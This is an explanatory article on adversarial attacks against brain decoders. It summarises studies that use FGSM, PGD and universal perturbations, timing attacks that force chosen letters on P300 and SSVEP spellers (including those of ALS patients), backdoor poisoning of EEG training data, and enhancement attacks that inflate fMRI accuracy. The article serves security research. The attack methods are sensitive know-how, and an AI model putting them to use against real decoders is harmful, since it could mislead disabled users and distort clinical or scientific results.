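# Adversarial vulnerability of neural-network brain decoders

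## Brain decoders and adversarial perturbations

A brain decoder is a computer model that takes recorded brain activity as input and outputs a task, an intended action, a symbol or a diagnosis. Many decoders are neural networks trained on labelled examples to match recordings to outputs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input chosen to alter the model's output. The altered recording can look the same as the original on a plot but change the decoder's output from "left hand" to "feet".

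Computer scientists first found adversarial vulnerability in image recognition. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, studied it in electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG decoders can steer wheelchairs and exoskeletons, and they can help clinicians look for awareness in patients with disorders of consciousness. A wrong output could drive a wheelchair user into danger or lead to a misdiagnosis.

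### From sensor to output

Many of these studies use a public dataset, BCI Competition IV-2a. (BCI stands for brain-computer interface, a decoder connected to a device.) Nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue while 22 electrodes each recorded 250 voltage readings a second. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, prepared these recordings in a typical way. They first applied a band-pass filter that kept only rhythms between 4 and 38 cycles per second, which removes slow voltage drift and mains hum. They then standardised each channel by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the recent average. Finally, they cut out 4.5 seconds around each cue. Each trial is then a table of 22 channels by 1,125 time samples, or 24,750 numbers.

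A neural network takes the trial as input and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision. A common choice is EEGNet, a convolutional network with only one or two thousand adjustable parameters. Its small learned filters detect rhythms over time and combine them across electrodes. In a working interface, a controller carries out the action that matches the decision, such as turning a wheelchair left.

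Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity far better than EEG but tracks it more slowly, and it needs a large scanner, so fMRI decoders are mostly used in research. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) used activation maps from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Each map has one number per voxel (a small cube of brain), which usually measures how much more active the voxel was during a task than during a control condition. After standardising each map, they trained a network to identify which of seven tasks, including gambling, language and working memory, the person had been doing, and it was correct 98.4% of the time.

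Other groups use different inputs. Matsui, Taki and colleagues flattened the brain's surface into an image, shrank it to 50 by 140 pixels, and still reached about 92% accuracy (*Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, 2022). Wang, Liang and colleagues used the sequence of scans over time instead of a summary map and reached 93.7% (*Decoding and mapping task states of the human brain via deep learning*, 2019). All these decoders output a label for researchers to study, often to find out which brain regions carry information about a task.

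EEG has a longer list of clinical applications. *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) surveys spelling devices for people who have lost control of their muscles, and the detection of seizures, Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

### The formal definition

Write x for a trial (or an activity map) and f(x) for the class that the decoder assigns to it. A perturbation δ is a table of the same shape as x, with one small number to add to each entry. It is adversarial, within a budget ε, when

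‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The bars stand for a measure of size, so the perturbed input is close to the original, but the decoder puts it in a different class.

Many papers replace f(x) in the second condition with the true label y. For EEG, this can count many of the decoder's ordinary errors as successful attacks. Rehman and Shafique's EEGNet classifies only 57% of unaltered trials correctly, so the other 43% satisfy f(x + δ) ≠ y even when δ is zero. In *ORBITAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) later address this by counting a trial as robust only if the decoder classifies it correctly without any attack and under each of four attacks.

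The definition also assumes that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. With a photograph, a person can check that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Nobody can identify "left hand" by looking at an EEG trace. But if the trace is altered after the recording, the label is still correct, because the alteration can't change what the person imagined.

The input x to a brain decoder is always a brain recording. In related work, *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) instead perturbed photographs fed to models that predict the brain's response to an image.

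### Measuring the size of a change

The two most common measures of perturbation size are the max norm and the Euclidean norm. The max norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single entry, so a limit of ε lets the attacker move every entry by up to ε in either direction. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change. The attacker can concentrate that change on one electrode at one instant or spread it thinly across all electrodes and times.

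The same number therefore means very different things under the two measures. If every one of the 24,750 entries in the EEG trial above moves by 0.005, the max norm of the change is 0.005, but its Euclidean norm is about 0.79, because the square root of 24,750 is about 157. The gap is wider for fMRI. McClure and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 95, reported as equivalent to a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel. The two figures agree if their maps had the 91 by 109 by 91 grid that Wang and colleagues give for the same project's scans. That grid has about 903,000 voxels, and a tenth of the square root of that number is about 95.

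Units matter just as much. Pixel brightness in an ordinary digital photograph comes in 256 steps, and a change smaller than one step is lost when the file is saved. Standardised EEG has no shared minimum step like this. An ε of 0.1 means a tenth of whatever the signal was divided by during preparation, and researchers divide by different quantities, sometimes within one paper. Zhang and Wu used three datasets: responses to a flashed image the person was watching for (the P300, a rise in voltage roughly a quarter to half a second after the flash), responses to feedback about errors, and the imagined movements described above.

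| Study and data | Scaling before the change | ε and measure | What ε amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu, P300 | Subtract the mean, divide by 10 | 0.1, max norm | 1 unit of the original recording (presumably a microvolt) |
| Zhang and Wu, error feedback | Divide by the standard deviation | 0.1, max norm | A tenth of a standard deviation |
| Zhang and Wu, imagined movement | Running standardisation | 0.05, max norm | A twentieth of a running standard deviation |
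| Rehman and Shafique, imagined movement | Running standardisation | 0.005, max norm | A two-hundredth of a running standard deviation |
| McClure and colleagues, fMRI maps | Divide by the standard deviation | 95, Euclidean | A tenth of a standard deviation per voxel, spread evenly |

Comparing budgets across papers without this information can easily mislead. On the imagined-movement data, Rehman and Shafique cut EEGNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points with ε = 0.005. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, attacked the same type of network on the same dataset with ε = 0.05, nominally ten times larger, and accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. The two budgets probably measure different things, since one EEGNet is unlikely to be that much more robust than another. Bindra specifies the Euclidean norm for the random perturbations but not for the attack. If the attack also used it, 0.05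 is a far tighter budget than 0.005 per entry, and the results roughly agree.

The stage at which a perturbation enters also matters. Zhang and Wu added theirs between preprocessing and the network, arguing that many systems send the preprocessed signal to a computer, a phone or the cloud. A perturbation added there reaches the network unchanged. One that enters at the electrode first passes through a filter, which removes any part outside the permitted band, and then through standardisation, which rescales the rest. An ε stated for the network's input must therefore be recalculated to account for both steps before it applies at the scalp.

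### Computing a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered trial, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct class. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL is a table of the same shape as x, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding entry of x increases. The sign function reduces each entry to its direction, +1 or −1. If the gradient is 0.02 for one reading and −3.1 for the next, FGSM adds ε to the first and subtracts ε from the second. It ignores the difference in size because the max norm lets every entry move by the full ε.

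Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed recordings, whereas the attack keeps θ fixed and changes the recording to raise the loss. An attacker tampering with a live signal does not know the true label y, so Zhang and Wu used the decoder's own prediction, f(x), instead. The attack still worked, even on decoders that were often wrong.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride. In the form that Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, give for EEG, it begins at a random point near the trial,

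x⁰ = x + ξ,

where each entry of ξ is a random number between −ε and ε, and then iterates

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget after every step. Under the max norm, it clips any entry that differs from its original value by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it scales a perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. Unlike FGSM, PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, so it can change direction where the loss curves. As *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) points out, FGSM is a one-step version of the same scheme.

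Rehman and Shafique ran 20 steps of size ε/4 from five random starting points. With ε = 0.005, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack pushes the model away from the correct answer. In a pilot, 10, 20 and 50 steps all gave the same average result, which suggests that more steps would do little further damage. The attack's advantage over FGSM was less than one percentage point at every budget they tried.

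### Kinds of attack

Both formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the decoder gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong answer. The attacker replaces y with the desired class and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss for that class goes down. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same. In a spelling device with dozens of characters, an untargeted attack produces gibberish, while a targeted attack can produce a sentence the attacker chose.

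Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. Developers who want to know the worst case would naturally test with this attack too. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Zhang and Wu imagine someone who buys a commercial headset, feeds it recordings, and trains a substitute network on the recordings and the headset's outputs. The attacker then computes a perturbation on the substitute and applies it to the real decoder. A perturbation that works on a model other than the one used to compute it is said to transfer. Zhang and Wu also describe an intermediate "gray-box" attack, in which the attacker knows the training data, perhaps because it is public, but not the network.

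All of these attacks alter the decoder's inputs while it is in use, without changing its parameters. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead corrupt what the decoder learns, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the decoder give an output the attacker chose whenever a trigger pattern appears.

### Noise, artefacts and drift

EEG is already noisy, so Zhang and Wu tested whether their attack did more harm than random noise of the same size, which they made by randomly adding or subtracting ε at every entry. On the imagined-movement data, with each person's trials split between training and testing, EEGNet scored 67.1% on clean trials, 65.5% with the random noise and 15.6% under attack. The ratio of signal to added disturbance was 25.5 decibels in both altered versions. The harm therefore came from how the changes were arranged, since random changes of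 the same size had little effect.

Enough random noise can also badly degrade a decoder. In Bindra's tests, Gaussian noise at a strength of 0.1 lowered EEGNet's accuracy by under 3 points, but noise at 0.5 lowered it by 31.

Artefacts are signals from sources other than the brain, such as a clenched jaw or an eye blink. They have recognisable shapes. A blink is a slow, large swing at the front of the head, and muscle activity is fast and spiky. Artefacts are often far bigger than any adversarial perturbation, and a technician can see them. They arise independently of the decoder's gradient, though a decoder may come to rely on one that accompanies a particular class in the training data (a shortcut feature). Bindra's tests included some ordinary disturbances of this kind and showed that a decoder can fail badly without an adversary. Silencing channels at the mildest setting, 0.1, lowered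 accuracy by about 16 points.

Drift is a change in the recordings from one session to the next, as when the cap sits differently or the person is tired. It affects a whole session, whereas an adversarial perturbation is usually tailored to a single trial. Some "clean" accuracies already include the effect of drift. Rehman and Shafique trained on one session and tested on another, and their unattacked EEGNet reached 57% accuracy. Zhang and Wu shuffled each person's trials before splitting them, and got 67%. Drift probably accounts for some of that gap, though the two studies also differed in sampling rate and in how much training data each network had.

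## Altering a single recording to change the decoder's output

### The first tests on EEG networks

Zhang and Wu (2019) appear to have been the first to run adversarial attacks on EEG networks. They applied the one-step FGSM attack to three convolutional networks. EEGNet was the smallest, DeepCNN had more layers and many more parameters, and ShallowCNN followed an older method that measures the strength of certain rhythms at different places on the scalp. The recordings came from eight people watching flashed images, 16 receiving feedback about errors, and nine imagining movements.

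In the flashed-image data, only about one flash in six shows the image the person is watching for, so a decoder that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Zhang and Wu therefore also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. A decoder that ignores its input scores 50% on this measure with two classes and 25% with four.

The table gives balanced accuracy before and after the attack. Each network had trained on other trials from the same person, and the attacker knew its parameters.

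| Data | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed images (2 classes) | 79% → 22% | 80% → 23% | 77% → 24% |
| Error feedback (2 classes) | 75% → 25% | 71% → 35% | 66% → 35% |
| Imagined movement (4 classes) | 67% → 16% | 53% → 26% | 75% → 17% |

Eight of the nine results are below chance. Networks tested on a person they had not trained on started out less accurate, and their accuracy also fell. EEGNet's dropped from 45% to 24% on imagined movement. Rehman and Shafique's PGD results from 2026 show that the weakness remains.

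Zhang and Wu also tested two possible protections for a decoder. The first was averaging, which P300 systems often use to bring out a weak response. Averaging ten responses to the same image raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 72% to 97%. But accuracy fell to 30% when the attacker perturbed each response before averaging, and to 3% when the attacker perturbed the average itself. Averaging reduces random noise because the noise differs from one response to the next. The ten perturbations presumably had a lot in common, so much of their effect remained.

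Converting the signal into a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is over time) and passing it to a different network didn't help either. The attack still cut balanced accuracy from 74% to 21%. Every step of the conversion has a gradient, so the attacker can trace the loss back to the raw voltages.

### Attacking without the decoder's parameters

An attacker who knows only the training data has to guess the type of network, and a wrong guess can make the attack much weaker. Perturbations made with another EEGNet cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy on the flashed images from 79% to 25%. Perturbations made with DeepCNN cut it to 30%, but those made with ShallowCNN cut it only to 65%.

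Networks that are sensitive to similar parts of the signal seem to be vulnerable to the same perturbations. The perturbations made for EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 cycles per second, in the first 0.8 seconds after the flash. Those for DeepCNN were a little more scattered, and those for ShallowCNN covered almost the whole range of times and frequencies. On imagined movement, though, EEGNet's perturbations hardly affected DeepCNN, whose accuracy fell from 53% to 51%.

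For the black-box test, Zhang and Wu trained the imagined-movement decoder on seven people and gave the attacker recordings from the other two to build a substitute model. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 56% to 24% when the substitute was also an EEGNet, and to 30% when it was a ShallowCNN. On the error-feedback task, the ShallowCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy only from 76% to 70%.

Some developers now start from a public encoder, a large network that has already learned to summarise EEG from many datasets, and adapt it to their own task. This makes the guess unnecessary. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) showed in *SW-ProxyCE* that an attacker can exploit the public encoder without querying the finished decoder.

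The attacker passes a few labelled recordings of the same task through the public encoder and averages the summaries for each class. The attacker then scores a new trial for each class by how closely its summary resembles that class's average. A correction step reduces the influence of features that vary a lot within a class. The scores have a gradient, so the attacker can run FGSM on them and use the altered trial against the private decoder.

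Cong and colleagues tried this on three tasks with four encoders. The perturbations transferred both to decoders whose developers had only added a final layer and to those whose developers had retrained the whole network. Keeping the finished decoder secret therefore protects it less than it did when every laboratory trained its own network from scratch.

### One pattern for every trial

FGSM computes a perturbation from the gradient at the finished trial. When the signal is live, the decoder has already received the trial by the time it is complete, so the attacker computes the perturbation too late to add it. This problem doesn't arise with a stored photograph.

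Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, got round this with a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern v that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every trial. Over n sample trials, the pattern has to satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ I[ f(xᵢ + v) ≠ f(xᵢ) ] ≥ r and ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

The indicator I is 1 if the decoder's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the first condition requires the pattern to change the answer on at least a fraction r of the trials. The second condition keeps the pattern within the budget.

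Liu and colleagues compared two ways of finding v. An existing method from image recognition goes through the trials one at a time. Whenever v fails on a trial, the method adds the smallest change that would make it succeed on that trial, then trims v back to the size limit. Their own method holds the network fixed and adjusts v by gradient descent to make the correct classes less probable on average over the training trials. This usually worked better, probably because it uses many trials at once.

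They used the same three networks and the same kinds of recording as Zhang and Wu, with a max-norm budget of 0.2. EEGNet's ordinary accuracy fell from 81% to 17% on flashed images, from 76% to 30% on error feedback and from 61% to 25% on imagined movement. Its balanced accuracies under attack were 50%, 50% and 25%, the same as for a decoder that always gives one answer, because the pattern had pushed nearly every trial into one class. The 17% fits this too, since about one flash in six is a target and the decoder was now calling almost everything a target. A perturbation made for one trial can do more damage, because it can push that trial away from its own correct class.

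The attacker can also choose which class the decoder outputs. Depending on the network and class, 83% to 100% of trials were assigned to the class the attacker chose. EEGNet labelled 15% of the imagined-movement trials "feet" before the attack and 99.9% after it. If the decoder controlled a wheelchair, a pattern like this could turn every command into "forward".

The budget was two to four times larger than Zhang and Wu's, which matters for imagined movement because random noise within the same limit lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 61% to 47%. Liu and colleagues also applied their patterns to a classical imagined-movement decoder with no neural network. At the full budget, random noise alone lowered its accuracy from 58% to 27%, about as low as the universal patterns did. The test at a quarter of the budget is more informative, because the noise lowered accuracy by only one point while the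 patterns lowered it to between 42% and 52%. On flashed images, the noise had almost no effect even at the full budget, so those results are easier to trust.

Some simpler versions of the attack also worked. Adding the same wave to every electrode cut EEGNet's accuracy on imagined movement to 36%, but left ShallowCNN's at its original 74%. Small patches, covering a few electrodes for a short time, were generally effective even at random positions in the trial, so the attacker would not need to know when a trial starts. Smaller patches were less effective.

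Other researchers have chosen more carefully which electrodes and moments to alter. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) describes SAGA, an attack by Feng and colleagues that altered only 5% of the data and reduced accuracy by an average of 77%.

### How a speller chooses a letter

A speller lets a person type by EEG. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two common types in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020). The decoders were classical statistical models, because these dominated practical spellers at the time. Like neural networks, these models have gradients, and the attacks use those gradients in much the same way.

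The P300 speller shows a grid of six rows and six columns, with 26 letters and ten other symbols. The user looks at one symbol while the rows and columns light up one at a time in random order. A P300 follows when the row or column containing that symbol lights up. After each flash, the decoder estimates the probability that the next 0.6 seconds of EEG contain a P300. The speller then outputs the symbol where the most likely row and column cross. A single response is hard to pick out from the background, so the speller repeats the 12 flashes, here up to 15 times. With 15 repetitions, one symbol takes 31.5 seconds.

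In the other type, 40 symbols flicker at once, each at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 times a second. Looking at one of them makes the visual areas at the back of the head oscillate at the same rate, a response called the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The decoder takes 1.25 seconds of EEG from nine electrodes. For each of the 40 rates, it finds the weighted mix of electrodes that correlates best with sine waves at that rate and its multiples. The speller outputs the symbol whose rate gives the highest correlation.

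### Forcing a letter by timing

To attack the P300 speller, Zhang and colleagues took each training response that contained no P300 and used the gradient to find the change that would make the decoder more likely to report one. They scaled these changes to equal length, added them together, filtered the sum to between 0.1 and 15 cycles per second and kept the first 350 milliseconds. They had this single short wave ready before the user began to type.

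This wave works for all 36 symbols because the attacker chooses the symbol by timing. To turn a 7 into a Z, the attacker adds the wave each time the row or column containing Z lights up and leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. If the wave starts at the wrong moment, it acts like ordinary noise.

They tested it on two people, with 100 symbols each and 15 repeats per symbol. Without an attack, the speller output the right symbol 91% of the time for one person and 93% for the other. With random noise of the same energy, accuracy was 92% and 91%. With the wave, accuracy fell to 4% and 5%, and the speller output the attacker's symbol 95% and 91% of the time. Even a perfect attack would leave accuracy at about 3%, because the attacker and the user want the same symbol one time in 36.

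With only five repeats, the attacker's success dropped to 83% and 71%. Repetition makes the speller more accurate, but it also gives the attacker more chances to add the wave.

The wave's strength is given in decibels below the recording. A difference of d decibels means that the recording's amplitude is 10^(d/20) times the wave's, so 20 decibels is a factor of 10. While it was present, the wave was 21.0 decibels below the recording for one person and 25.6 for the other, or about 1/11 and 1/19 of the recording's amplitude. On a plot, the traces before and after the attack almost completely overlap.

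These ratios make the wave seem less important than it is. Most of an EEG recording is background activity unrelated to the flashes, and the P300 is only a small part of the total, so the wave can be invisible in the recording without being tiny compared with the P300 it imitates. Repetition brings out the P300 because it always arrives at about the same delay after a flash. The attacker's wave also arrives at a fixed delay, so repetition brings it out too.

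### Forcing a letter by flicker

The SSVEP attack needs a separate pattern for each symbol. For each person, Zhang and colleagues used 40 trials to find patterns that raised the recording's correlation with the flicker rate of the attacker's chosen symbol, then tested them on another 200 trials. They kept the patterns about 25 decibels below the recording, or roughly 1/18 of its amplitude.

The study covers eight people from a group of 35, chosen because the speller worked best for them, with 80% to 90% of symbols correct. Under attack, the speller produced the attacker's symbol 75% to 100% of the time for six of them, and 58% and 17% of the time for the other two. The remaining 27 people might be easier to attack, since the decoder picks up their real responses less reliably, but the study includes no attacks on them.

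The two resistant people were vulnerable when Zhang and colleagues applied the same patterns to a second decoder, which splits the signal into several frequency bands before comparing it with the sine waves. The attacker succeeded 92% and 90% of the time. For one of the two people, the second decoder was also more accurate without an attack, getting 98% of symbols correct compared with 88% for the first. Their resistance evidently depended on the decoder as well as the person, and a more accurate decoder can be easier to attack.

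When magnified ten times, a pattern made to force the decoder to choose the 13-cycle symbol is visibly synchronized with a 13-cycle sine wave. The attack adds a faint copy of the response that the decoder is built to detect, which makes it easier to explain than many attacks on neural networks. Random noise spread over all frequencies had little effect. A plain sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker rate did much more harm, lowering accuracy from 80% to 48% in the worst case. Later attackers used simple square waves against SSVEP decoders, according to *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024).

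### Patients with ALS

People with diseases such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, are the most likely to depend on a speller. Zhang and colleagues repeated the P300 attack on public eight-electrode recordings from eight ALS patients. They used ten repeats per symbol and a somewhat stronger wave, about 1/13 to 1/14 of the recording's amplitude.

The main article describes these experiments as successful, but the detailed results in its supplement are mixed. The attacker's success rate ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged 55%. Under attack, four patients spelled only 3% to 10% of symbols correctly, while another spelled 98% correctly, down from 100%. Each patient had only 14 test symbols, so the individual figures are rough, but differences this large between patients are unlikely to be chance.

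A successful attack on such a patient could do serious harm. The wrong letters would appear on the screen, but a patient with no other means of communication could not tell anyone they were wrong. If the patient gave up, doctors might conclude that he or she could not communicate at all.

A P300 attack wave made from one patient's recordings had almost no effect on another patient, and success fell quickly if the wave started late. The attacker therefore needs recordings from the person under attack and the exact times of the flashes, and both depend on access to the equipment. SSVEP patterns usually worked across people, and they still worked fairly well when they started late. This makes sense because the flicker rate is the same for everyone and a delayed sine wave still has the right frequency.

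### Estimates and anatomical maps

Some decoders output a number instead of a class. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate how drowsy a driver is (15 people) or how fast someone will react to a visual signal (17 people). The models, one linear and the other a small neural network, used the strength of two slow rhythms, theta and alpha, at each electrode.

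Meng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the decoder's output by at least 0.2, since a decoder that estimates a continuous value has no decision boundary. The neural network's average drowsiness estimate, for instance, rose from 0.37 to 0.57. At least 99% of attacks succeeded in every setting, while random noise of similar size never raised the output enough to count. Perturbations made for the linear model also worked on the neural network, and vice versa.

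A shift of 0.2 is about as large as the models' ordinary errors (0.13 to 0.24), so a single altered estimate would not look odd. But a constant push in one direction doesn't cancel out over many estimates, as ordinary errors partly can. The experiments pushed the outputs up, but the same method can push them down, and a driver whose drowsiness score is too low might never be warned to take a break.

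A small test used brain anatomy instead of activity, so the model was not strictly a brain decoder. A structural connectome is a table of the nerve-fibre connections between brain regions, estimated from a type of MRI scan. In *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, Srinivasan, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify a person's sex from connections among 379 regions, using scans from 309 adults and 135 children and young people. Their best network was 83% accurate on the younger group. Under FGSM, its accuracy fell below 40% once ε reached 0.0005, though that ε is hard to compare with the EEG budgets because the inputs are on a different scale.

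A simpler graph network was slightly less accurate without an attack (79%) but the most robust to one. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the more accurate graph network was fragile partly because it was more complex. Size alone can't explain this, because an ordinary network with about 15 times as many parameters was the second most robust of the three. Their other suggestion, that the fragile network had learned noise in the training scans, seems more plausible. They report no comparison with random noise, so it's unclear how much of the drop in accuracy required a deliberate attack.

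### Implanted decoders

All the brain recordings in these attacks came from outside the skull, but the fastest and most accurate speech decoders use electrodes inside it. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that kept its word error rate below 5% across 248 hours of conversation. The user, a man with ALS, had 256 electrodes in the speech areas of his brain.

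There appears to be no published adversarial test of an implanted speech or movement decoder. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023), a study in monkeys, and *ALIGN* (2026), which deals with speech, use "adversarial" to describe a way of keeping a decoder accurate from day to day, not an attack on it. One network learns to detect which session a recording came from, and another learns to remove the differences that identify the session.

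Khanday and colleagues added random noise, constant offsets and slow drift to their training data, which should help with ordinary disturbances. The EEG experiments give little reason to expect this to stop an attack, since most of the EEG decoders were also robust to random noise. But the EEG results can't be assumed to apply to implanted electrodes, which pick up the firing of small groups of nerve cells and whose decoder takes counts and signal strengths for every 20 milliseconds as input.

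Most of the leading speech systems also pass the decoder's output through a language model, which favours likely sequences of words. The language model might repair the scattered errors that an untargeted attack causes. It might also help an attacker who wants the decoder to produce a chosen sentence, by turning a partly successful attempt into fluent text.

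## Backdoors and falsely improved accuracy in altered datasets

Decoders learn from their training examples, so altering a dataset can affect every decoder later trained on it, whereas altering one recording affects only one output. Researchers also use datasets to measure how well decoders work, so an altered dataset can make a useless decoder look excellent. The person who alters it may be an outsider who wants to control a device or a researcher who wants a better result.

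### Planting a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to a small share of the training trials and gives them all the same label, such as "feet". The decoder learns the usual features of each class from the other trials, but it also learns to output "feet" when the trigger is present. It works normally unless the attacker adds the trigger to a live trial. The developer's tests don't reveal the backdoor because the test trials don't contain the trigger.

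*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to demonstrate such an attack with EEG. The trigger was a series of brief pulses resembling ordinary electrical interference, which an attacker could introduce during recording. The altered trials all came from one person and equalled about a tenth of the remaining training data, which the attacker did not need to see. With the strongest pulses, EEGNet assigned 87% to 98% of triggered trials to the attacker's class, depending on the task, and its accuracy on clean trials barely changed. With the weakest pulses, it assigned only 6% to 17% of triggered trials to that class.

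The pulse strength required varied widely between datasets. The strongest pulses were 1% of the raw recording's standard deviation on the flashed-image data and 150% on the imagined-movement data. A 150% pulse is hard to call subtle, although later filtering removes part of it.

The altered trials could get into a training set through someone who collects or processes the data. An attacker could also publish a dataset and wait for others to use it. Meng and colleagues point out that people can't easily judge by eye whether an EEG trace is valid, and developers seldom look at the raw traces.

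### A filter as the trigger

Every EEG decoder in these studies receives filtered signals. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) hid the trigger in an extra filter, which adds to each channel small amounts of the others. The proportions don't change over time, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial starts.

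They tested the backdoor on three public datasets of the same kinds Zhang and Wu had used. In each, they filtered 5% of the training trials and gave them the attacker's label. The table shows the results for EEGNet on a person it had not trained on. "Success" is the share of filtered trials from other classes that the decoder assigned to the attacker's class.

| Data | Balanced accuracy on clean trials, without → with backdoor | Success, without → with backdoor |
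|---|---|---|
| Error feedback (2 classes) | 66% → 65% | 21% → 92% |
| Imagined movement (4 classes) | 48% → 47% | 11% → 94% |
| Flashed images (2 classes) | 63% → 61% | 5% → 98% |

The two other neural networks gave similar results, with success between 90% and 98%. When the networks were trained and tested on the same person's data, success ranged from 41% to 97%. Meng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller training sets. For error feedback, 5% of one person's training trials is about 14 trials.

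The largest loss of clean accuracy was about five percentage points, for DeepCNN on flashed images. A developer would probably miss even that loss, because they would have no clean version of the dataset for comparison. The backdoor attack on EEGNet also needed few altered trials. Across the three datasets, its success rate averaged about 50% when 1% of the training trials were altered and 90% when 4% were.

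An attacker can also use a filter against a decoder trained on clean data. Meng and colleagues used gradient descent to find a single filter that raised the decoder's loss across many trials, with a penalty for changing the signal too much. They then searched for the filter that changed the signal least while still reducing balanced accuracy to chance. EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 50% on error feedback, from 66% to 25% on imagined movement and from 81% to 48% on flashed images. Random filters lowered it by at most one percentage point.

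The search was designed to lower accuracy to chance, so the drop itself is less informative than how little the signal had to change. When plotted, the filtered traces almost cover the originals, and average maps of activity across the scalp look nearly identical. Filters computed on one network also brought the other two networks' accuracy close to chance. Zhang and Wu's trial-by-trial perturbations had transferred between networks much less reliably, but the two studies did not match the size of the changes, so filters may not inherently transfer better.

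### Raising accuracy without improving the decoder

An enhancement attack subtly alters a whole dataset, including the part used for testing, to make decoding accuracy look better than it is. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (Rosenblatt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on functional connectomes, which are tables of correlations between the fMRI activity of pairs of brain regions. Researchers use them to predict traits such as attention or intelligence, usually with modest success.

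The attack added a faint pattern to the connectomes. This pattern was correlated with the score the model was meant to predict, so a model trained on the altered data could use it to predict the score. Wu, Li and colleagues report in *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior* that such patterns can make predictions almost perfect. The original and altered connectomes correlated at 0.99, and other analyses of the data were unaffected, so a routine check would probably not have revealed the change.

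That method works for numerical scores but not for categories such as diagnoses. Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023), in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, extended the attack to categories by using a model's gradient. Their main dataset contained resting fMRI scans from 245 people: 117 with no diagnosis, 46 with schizophrenia, 44 with bipolar disorder and 38 with ADHD. They divided each brain into 268 regions, which gives 35,778 pairwise correlations per person.

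The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the people into groups and hold one group out.
2. Train a model on everyone else.
3. For each held-out person, compute how the model's loss for the true diagnosis changes with each entry in the connectome.
4. Move the connectome a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, so that the model favours the true diagnosis more strongly.
5. Hold out the next group and repeat until every connectome has moved.

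Each held-out connectome x becomes x − λg, where g is the gradient of the loss, scaled to length one, and λ is the step size. This attack lowers the loss instead of raising it as an ordinary adversarial attack does.

In the simplest case, a linear model with two classes multiplies each entry in a person's data by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the attack adds εw to the data of everyone in one class and subtracts it from the data of everyone in the other. Each round holds out only a small fraction of the people, so w hardly changes between rounds. The data in each class therefore shift in nearly the same direction, which opens a gap between the classes that any model later trained on the data can use to separate them.

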